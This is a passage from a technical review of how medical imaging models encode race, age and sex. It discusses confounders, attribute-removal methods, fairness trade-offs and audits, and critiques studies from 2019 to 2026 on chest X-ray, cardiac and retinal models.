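Knowing which signal in the images reveals race would make it easier to judge whether a model uses race. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (Duffy, Clarke and colleagues, 2022) found that age and sex could produce most of this signal in heart ultrasound. The study trained video networks from scratch to predict demographics, so these are not SPLIT results. A network trained at Stanford identified sex with an AUC of 0.93 on new Stanford patients. Its AUCs for race were 0.71 to 0.74 at Stanford and 0.63 to 0.71 at Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles. Networks trained at Cedars-Sinai on the same view of the heart had race AUCs of only 0.54 to 0.60.

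Duffy and colleagues then varied the link between race and sex. At a bias of 80%, for example, 80% of the White patients were men and 80% of the others were women. They did the same with race and age, dividing patients at 65. As the imbalance changed, the AUC for telling White from non-White patients ranged from 0.53 to 0.85. At the top of that range, a network could do well just by recognising sex or age. Changing the racial balance hardly affected networks that predicted sex or age, whose AUCs stayed between 0.80 and 0.84.

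Patients' other illnesses alone predicted whether they were White with an AUC of 0.62, about as well as the Cedars-Sinai video networks did. Many of those illnesses are visible on a heart scan. This is good evidence that confounders *can* explain race prediction in heart ultrasound, where the signal is weak. That explanation is harder to extend to chest X-rays, because the confounders that Gichoya and colleagues measured predicted race with an AUC of only 0.65, while models using the images exceeded 0.95.

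### What the signal in X-rays might be

More recent work suggests that how an X-ray was made contributes to the signal. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, asked whether the signal lies in pixel brightness rather than anatomy. The number of pixels in each shade of grey, without their positions, was enough to predict race. Gichoya and colleagues had found no signal in average brightness, so the useful information must be in the rest of the distribution. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that technical settings also contribute, including the direction from which the X-ray was taken.

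*An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2025), a study of heart MRI, also found most of the signal outside the organ of interest. Networks predicted race accurately even after the researchers removed the heart from the images, and less accurately from images cropped tightly around the heart. The networks responded most to fat under the skin and to imaging artefacts.

*RadDiff* (2026) presents a system that describes in words how two sets of scans differ. Its developers trained a classifier on 15,000 chest X-rays, selected the images it labelled White or Asian with over 95% confidence, and compared the two sets. They attribute race prediction largely to non-biological confounders. The method is better at suggesting explanations than confirming them, because the classifier may not rely on the differences that the system finds.

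If image acquisition supplies much of the signal, cleaning up the images should lower the SPLIT score. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, tested this with a DenseNet-121 initialized with ImageNet weights. They kept only frontal views and one X-ray per patient, and trained the network on MIMIC-CXR to detect disease. A new final layer trained to predict race then had an AUC of 0.64 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.62 on CheXpert, far below the scores from 2021 and 2023. An earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues, which retrained only the final layers of a disease network, found a similar AUC of 0.66. The choice of images may explain part of the gap, but Sutariya and Petersen also used a different mix of racial groups and diseases in their test set.

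Cropping each image to a box around the lungs lowered the AUC for race on CheXpert from 0.623 to 0.593, while the AUC for disease barely changed, from 0.742 to 0.738. Blacking out everything except the lungs and a margin around them lowered the AUC for race further, to 0.566, but also lowered the AUC for disease to 0.696. Sutariya and Petersen conclude that cropping can reduce the encoding of race. On MIMIC-CXR, however, cropping barely changed the AUC for race, from 0.639 to 0.641. Sutariya and Petersen used CheXpert only for testing, so they must have trained the race layer on MIMIC-CXR. The lower AUC on CheXpert after cropping may mean only that this layer transferred less well to another hospital. Training a new layer on CheXpert features would show whether those features actually hold less information about race after cropping.

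## Whether encoding a protected attribute makes a medical model unfair

Making race harder to read from a model's features is worthwhile only if it makes diagnoses fairer. *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues, 2023) sets out the short argument for doing so and the limits of that argument.

### The argument for features without group membership

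If the features h are statistically independent of a patient's group a, then so is anything a head computes from h. Any head trained on h will therefore flag the same share of patients in every group. This requires full independence, which is much stronger than what linear erasure provides.

Flagging the same share of each group is often the wrong goal, because disease rates differ. Far more women than men have breast cancer, so a detector that flagged equal shares of both would make many needless mistakes. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proves a lower limit on the resulting errors. In the simplest case, a model that flags a share q of a group in which a share p has the disease must be wrong about at least |q − p| of that group. If q is the same for two groups, their error rates add up to at least the difference between their disease rates. At the CheXpert rates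 for pleural effusion (41% for White patients and 33% for Black patients), the error rates must add up to at least 8 points. At least one group must then have an error rate of half that or more, as *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) notes. A perfect detector would flag 41% of White patients and 33% of Black patients, which violates the equal-shares requirement.

A weaker requirement is that the features be independent of the group among patients with the same diagnosis. This guarantees equal false positive and false negative rates, and it still allows the features to reveal the group when disease rates differ between groups. But it conflicts with calibration, which means that among patients given a 60% risk, 60% have the disease. Suppose a score is three times as common in patients with effusion as in those without, in both groups. A patient with that score has a 68% chance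 of effusion in the group with the 41% disease rate and a 60% chance in the other, so a model that reports the same risk for both groups is wrong for at least one.

Both requirements also ignore differences in how ill patients are. If one group tends to come to hospital with more advanced disease, the encoder can match the groups only by giving the same features to patients who are not equally ill. Petersen and colleagues conclude that removing group membership is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness.

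In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) prove that removing group information from a model's features can't be both effective and harmless if the test data follow the same distribution as the training data. Removal is effective if ordinary training would have put group information into the features. It is harmless if the new features contain as much information about the label as the whole image does. The proof assumes that ordinary training keeps only information that helps to predict the label. Any group information in the features therefore helps with prediction, and it helps just as much on test data from the same distribution, so removing it leaves the features with less information about the label.

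Real networks don't satisfy that assumption. In the SPLIT experiments, the features of a disease model trained only on White patients encoded race, and so did even those of an untrained network. Removing such incidental information may do no harm, but it doesn't help a head that wasn't using it. The theorem is still a good guide to when removal should improve accuracy, which is when the training data contain a correlation that won't hold where the model is used.

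### Varying how strongly a model encodes age

In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) varied how strongly a network encoded age and measured how its fairness changed. The network had one encoder and two heads, one for a disease and one for age. They multiplied the training signal from the age head by a factor before it reached the encoder. A positive factor makes the encoder represent age more clearly, a negative one makes it hide age, and zero gives an ordinary disease model. They trained 125 models for each experiment, using 25 factors with five random starts each.

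They then froze each encoder and fitted a linear probe for age. For the ordinary model trained to detect effusion in chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the probe's average error was 11.9 years. Always guessing the average age gives an error of 13.6 years, and a network trained to predict age gets 6.4.

Their measure of unfairness is how quickly the true and false positive rates change with age, taken as the average size of two logistic regression slopes. At a value of 0.01, the odds of a positive result change by about 10% per decade of life. (Brown and colleagues describe this as a change in performance, but a logistic slope gives a change in odds.)

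They repeated the experiment after dropping some training images to strengthen or remove the link between age and effusion:

| Training data | Age gap between patients with and without effusion | Correlation between the probe's error and unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | About 0 years | 0.116 (not significant) |
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.224 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | −0.668 |

A negative correlation means that models from which age was harder to predict were fairer. Encoding age therefore mattered little by itself, but in proportion to how well age predicted the disease in the training data. Among models whose age probes were wrong by 8.5 to 9.5 years, unfairness averaged 0.0016 after training on balanced data and 0.0384 after training on biased data.

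The result was similar for race when models predicted cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) in CheXpert. The more accurately a probe could read race from a model, the less fair the model tended to be, with a correlation of 0.469. Some of the fairer models were as accurate as the ordinary model.

Brown and colleagues found no clear effect of age encoding on fairness for acne in a skin-disease model (correlation −0.177, p = 0.07), although acne patients were on average 18.6 years younger than the others and the model was much worse at recognising acne in older people. The correlation is not far from the −0.224 that they count as evidence of a shortcut for effusion, so I would not read the result as showing that age encoding is harmless for acne.

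This is the strongest evidence that encoding can cause unfairness, because the researchers changed the encoding themselves. But hiding age also made some models less accurate, and a less accurate model can have different error rates for reasons unrelated to age. The test also shows only whether a shortcut is present, not how large its effect is.

### Attribute AUC and error gaps across thousands of models

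Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for the same relationship on a larger scale in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, covering four tasks, four attributes (age, race, sex, and sex combined with race), six training methods, 12 settings for each method and three random starts. They then trained a linear probe to predict the attribute from each network's features.

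The study compared underdiagnosis rates across subgroups, using the false positive rate for "no finding" and the false negative rate for a disease. The rates differed by as much as 30 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80.

Across models with different training settings, a higher attribute AUC went with a larger gap:

| Task | Attribute | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | Age | 0.82 |
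| No finding | Sex and race | 0.81 |
| Cardiomegaly | Age | 0.81 |
| Effusion | Race | 0.71 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | Sex | 0.59 |

Probes also recovered attributes from models for eye and skin images, and those models had subgroup gaps too.

Yang and colleagues' correlations don't establish that medical models use demographic shortcuts, although the researchers say their results confirm it. A learning rate that makes a network encode age more strongly may also widen the gap in some other way. Brown and colleagues' experiment makes a causal explanation more plausible, at least where the attribute predicts the label.

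Some training methods reduced the gaps on new patients from the same hospital. For cardiomegaly, ordinary models' miss rates differed by 20 points between the youngest and oldest groups. Group DRO and an adversarial method that hides the attribute closed this gap while keeping overall AUC similar. But for "no finding", models with smaller gaps in error rates had larger gaps in calibration (correlations from −0.45 to −0.85, depending on the attribute) and lower average precision.

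### Fairness at a new hospital

Yang and colleagues then tested the models on X-rays from other sources in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models that were more accurate on their training source were also more accurate on the other sources, but fairer models did not reliably stay fairer. For effusion and age, the correlation between the fairness gap on the training source and the gap elsewhere was 0.98. For pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50, so models that were fairer on the training source tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of 16 combinations of task and attribute, five had a negative correlation and three had a positive correlation below 0.5.

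A gap between women and men can appear when a model is used on a different dataset. One model, trained on CheXpert to recognise healthy X-rays, wrongly classified sick women and sick men as healthy at almost the same rate on that dataset. On MIMIC-CXR, that error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

A hospital usually can't test every candidate model on its own patients before adopting one. Yang and colleagues therefore asked which measurement from the original hospital best identifies a model that will be fair elsewhere. Across 42 combinations of dataset, task and attribute, they considered only models with nearly the best accuracy and compared the model each measurement selected with the fairest one at the new site. Selecting the model whose features contained the least information about the attribute worked better than selecting the one with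 the smallest fairness gap at the original hospital. Among training methods, the adversarial one gave the smallest gaps at new sites.

This fits Jones and colleagues' account, since a correlation between age and disease at one hospital may not hold at another. The statistical support is weaker than it looks. The paper compares the two ways of choosing a model with a rank test and reports a p-value of about 10⁻⁹³, but that test couldn't produce such a small number from 42 results on each side. The researchers seem to have applied it to 1,000 random resamplings of those results. Taking more resamplings would make the p-value smaller without adding evidence.

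### Removing attributes from frozen features

*Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found much less connection between encoding and fairness. A foundation model is a large pretrained model reused for many tasks, often by freezing its encoder and training only a new head. The study used 230,697 MIMIC-CXR images from 60,518 patients and covered ten findings and 24 patient attributes, which were age, sex, race, body-mass index and 20 diagnoses from hospital records. None of the six main encoders was trained on MIMIC-CXR.

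To remove an attribute, Kim and colleagues used residualization:

1. Fit a linear regression that predicts each feature from the attribute.
2. Subtract the prediction from the feature: h′ = h − ĥ(a), where ĥ(a) is the feature vector predicted for attribute value a.
3. Train a new linear head on h′ to detect the finding.
4. Subtract its AUC from that of a head trained on the original features.

For example, if a feature averages 2 in men and 0 in women, a man's value of 2.5 becomes 0.5, while a woman's value of 0.5 stays 0.5. A linear probe can no longer use the difference in averages. The table shows the results for five attributes. The odds ratio compares the odds of a finding in patients with and without the attribute. The last column gives the average absolute value of its logarithm, where 0 means no association.

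| Attribute | How well a linear probe reads it | AUC lost after removal | Association with the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | AUC 0.774 | 0.018 | 0.383 |
| Atrial fibrillation (irregular heartbeat) | AUC 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.347 |
| Age | R² 0.555 | 0.012 | 0.226 |
| Race (Black or White) | AUC 0.830 | 0.0015 | 0.237 |
| Sex | AUC 0.942 | Under 0.001 | 0.091 |

Removing the attribute that was easiest to read lowered the models' AUC the least. Across all combinations of attribute, finding and model, the attribute's association with the finding explained 50.6% of the variation in lost AUC. For the 22 attributes with two values, adding the probe's AUC explained only 0.6 percentage points more. Association doesn't fully explain the loss, since race was slightly more associated with the findings than age was, but removing race lowered AUC by only an eighth as much. Kim and colleagues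 suggest that race is linked to only a few findings, largely through other illnesses.

Kim and colleagues then removed heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age together. Overall AUC fell by 0.026, but the gaps between the sexes and between age groups didn't narrow. They widened by 0.0003 on average, and only 58 of 120 shrank. Kim and colleagues describe these three attributes as having the highest odds ratios, but in their table acute kidney injury has a higher odds ratio than two of them. These three are the attributes whose removal lowered AUC the most.

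The gap in AUC between the best and worst of four racial groups averaged 0.069 across nine models. Removing race from the six main models changed their average gap only from 0.071 to 0.070. Removing heart failure and atrial fibrillation raised it to 0.079, whether or not race was also removed.

### Testing the 2026 result

The main data all come from one Boston hospital, where most images were taken with portable machines, often in intensive care or emergency units. A smaller check on CheXpert data also found a race gap that persisted, even though removing race barely lowered AUC. CheXpert has no linked diagnoses, so the results for heart failure and other illnesses couldn't be tested on it.

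The removal was also only linear. Afterwards, a small neural network could still predict sex with an AUC of 0.97 and race with 0.91, better than the linear probes did before removal. When Kim and colleagues erased five attributes with a nonlinear method, heart failure and age still mattered most and sex and race least, which makes the ranking more credible. But this result doesn't show that nonlinear removal would leave the subgroup gaps unchanged.

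A small loss of AUC also doesn't rule out that the original head used sex. Kim and colleagues trained a new head after each removal, which could make up for the lost information with other features. And because sex is a weak predictor of these findings, a head that used it would gain little overall AUC.

The comparison between 0.069 and 0.0015 is also hard to interpret. The first is a difference between groups and the second is a change in overall accuracy, so there is no reason for them to be similar. Random error in the estimates would be enough to produce a positive gap between the best and worst of four groups. Averaged over findings, the AUCs of the racial groups were nearly equal, ranging from 0.752 to 0.767.

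The most serious problem is that residualization can hardly change this kind of gap. For a linear head with weights w,

w·h′ = w·h − w·ĥ(a)

If a is race, the last term is the same for everyone in a racial group. Removing race shifts every score in a group by the same amount, so the order of the scores, and therefore the group's AUC, stays the same. The AUC gap between groups can change only because the researchers trained a new head.

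Such a shift can still make a large difference to patients. Suppose sick and healthy patients score 3 and 1 in one group, and 1 and −1 in another. The AUC is perfect in both groups, but with a common threshold of 2, the model finds every sick patient in the first group and none in the second. Subtracting each group's average gives scores of 1 and −1 in both, and a threshold of 0 then makes no mistakes. This reduces the gap in missed diagnoses from 100 percentage points to zero without changing the AUC in either group.

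### Do the studies conflict?

Much of the apparent conflict comes from measuring different gaps. Brown et al. and Yang et al. measured error rates at a threshold, which depend on shifts between groups. Kim et al. tested whether removal narrowed gaps in AUC, which mostly don't depend on those shifts. They also found gaps of 0.14 to 0.17 in false positive rates by age and race, but they measured these in the original models, before removal.

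Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, also used frozen encoders and linear removal, but they measured error rates. They erased sex, race and age from CheXpert features with LEACE, then trained heads with one hidden layer. With the encoder BiomedCLIP, patients under 40 had an underdiagnosis rate 16.7 points above that of the largest age group before erasure and 5.4 points above it afterwards. With RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on X-rays, the gap fell from 13.6 to 10.1 points. Erasure lowered AUC by 0.01 to 0.02.

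Removing linear information from frozen features can narrow a gap in error rates, even though a nonlinear probe could still predict sex from RAD-DINO's features with an AUC of 0.994. The result is less clear for race. With BiomedCLIP, the gap between Black and White patients fell from 9.5 to 4.4 points, but the uncertainty was large enough that it may not have changed at all. With RAD-DINO, the gap barely changed. For patients over 80, erasure turned a gap of 2.7 points in their favour into one of 3.5 points against them. Askari and Golnari erased all three attributes together and ran only three random starts, so they can't show that erasing age information alone caused the reversal.

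The studies also changed different things. Brown and colleagues and Yang and colleagues trained the encoder on the disease task, so training it to encode less information about age could also change how it represented the disease. With a frozen encoder, removing an attribute changes only what the new head receives. The findings are therefore compatible even if an attribute matters in the first situation and hardly at all in the second.

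### Shortcuts and shared signs of disease

Even if removing age makes a model less accurate, the model may not have been using age as a shortcut. For example, glaucoma and ageing both change the optic disc, so removing the direction for age may also remove signs of glaucoma. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, tried to separate these explanations by pairing each patient who has a disease with a healthy one of the same sex and nearly the same age. Within such pairs, age and sex barely help predict the diagnosis. If removing them still makes the model less accurate, the features for the disease must overlap with those for age and sex.

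On PAPILA, an eye dataset whose healthy volunteers are younger than its glaucoma patients, removing age and sex lowered AUC by 0.032 to 0.090. In 79 pairs matched on age, the drop disappeared. For cardiomegaly in NIH chest X-rays, a small drop remained after matching on age and disappeared after matching on sex as well. Sharma concludes that shortcuts best explain every drop in the study.

But the test can miss overlap. When Sharma artificially shifted the features of glaucoma patients along the age direction, removing age and sex lowered AUC by 0.125 in the full data, but the overlap measured in the matched pairs was only 0.007. The new head had rebuilt most of the missing signal from other features. A drop in AUC that disappears after matching also doesn't necessarily come from a spurious correlation. If a disease is more common in older people, age is legitimate evidence about it, although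 relying on age may still lead a model to flag too many healthy older patients.

Sharma's results agree with Kim and colleagues' in showing that models that encode an attribute more strongly don't necessarily rely on it more. On PAPILA, age was much easier to read from the retinal model RETFound than from the general-purpose DINOv2 (R² of 0.65 versus 0.34), but removing age and sex hurt DINOv2 more.

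Further training can also change how strongly a model's scores correlate with age. After Sharma fine-tuned part of RETFound on PAPILA, the model's AUC for glaucoma hardly changed, from 0.826 to between 0.827 and 0.837. But the correlation between age and the glaucoma score in healthy eyes rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50. On a larger dataset with a weaker link between age and glaucoma, that correlation rose only from 0.11 to about 0.15.

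### Foundation models compared with other models and with radiologists

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, examined a foundation model's encoder, which its developers had trained on more than 800,000 X-rays from India and the United States. They compared it with a DenseNet-121 trained on CheXpert. They tested for differences between the sexes and between each pair of three racial groups along the three main directions of variation in each model's features. Ten of the 12 tests were significant for the foundation model and four for the DenseNet.

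Disease detectors built on the foundation model also had larger subgroup gaps. Glocker and colleagues scored them by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. The score for women was about 7% below the model's average across groups for "no finding", and the score for Black patients was about 11% below average for effusion.

Stronger encoding and larger gaps occurred together here, but the comparison covered only two encoders. The DenseNet was trained on CheXpert, while the foundation model's encoder stayed frozen because its developers didn't release the weights. The foundation model was also less accurate overall, which may explain some of the gaps.

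*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared a foundation model with radiologists at identifying patients' demographics from X-rays. The model, CheXzero, learned from X-rays paired with written reports, without disease labels. On 480 images balanced by age, sex and race, linear probes identified women with an AUC of 0.92, patients aged 18 to 40 with 0.94 and Black patients with 0.78. Three radiologists did fairly well on sex, much worse on age and barely better than chance on race. The comparison favours the model because the probes were trained on labelled examples, while the radiologists had no training for the task.

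CheXzero was about as accurate as radiologists on 666 CheXpert images, but its underdiagnosis gaps were larger than theirs. The researchers suggest that its encoding of demographics could explain this, but they didn't test that explanation, and other differences between the model and radiologists could also be responsible. If Black patients are as rare in this test set as in CheXpert as a whole, it contains only about 36 images of them, so the race gaps are very uncertain. Compared with a conventional disease model, CheXzero had smaller gaps on MIMIC-CXR and generally larger ones on data from other hospitals.

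### What an auditor can conclude from a positive probe

A positive probe result shows that a head could use the attribute, but not that the current model treats anyone unfairly. Nearly every image encoder gives a positive result, so the result also does little to distinguish a risky model from a safe one.

Comparing probe scores between models can be more useful. If several models have similar accuracy and will be used at hospitals where nobody has tested them, Yang and colleagues' 2024 results are a reason to prefer the one that encodes the protected attribute least. This comparison doesn't replace testing the model at the new hospital.

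To find out whether a model is unfair, an auditor has to measure error rates by group at the threshold doctors will use, with enough patients in each group. The auditor also has to check calibration separately, since models with smaller gaps in error rates can have larger gaps in calibration. Kim and colleagues recommend looking first at the attributes most strongly associated with the disease among local patients. That is a sensible way to look for information the model relies on, but in their data it would put sex near the bottom of the list, and protected groups should be included whatever their odds ratios.

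If there is a gap, the auditor can test whether encoding contributes to it by removing the attribute and measuring the same gap again. Keeping the head fixed during this test shows how much the existing head relied on the attribute. The auditor can then train a new head to see whether the removed information can be replaced. Comparing matched patients can help rule out differences in age or sex between the sick and the healthy. An auditor who can retrain the encoder can also run Brown and colleagues' test.

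Privacy requires a separate audit. Askari and Golnari tested whether an attacker could tell that a patient's images had been used to train a head. In all 72 CheXpert tests, a patient's risk was almost unrelated to how clearly the features revealed their age, sex or race. The type of head and the length of training affected the risk far more. On RAD-DINO features, the attack had an AUC of 0.694 against a linear head and 0.907 against a larger head trained for 30 passes through the data, although the two heads detected disease about equally well.
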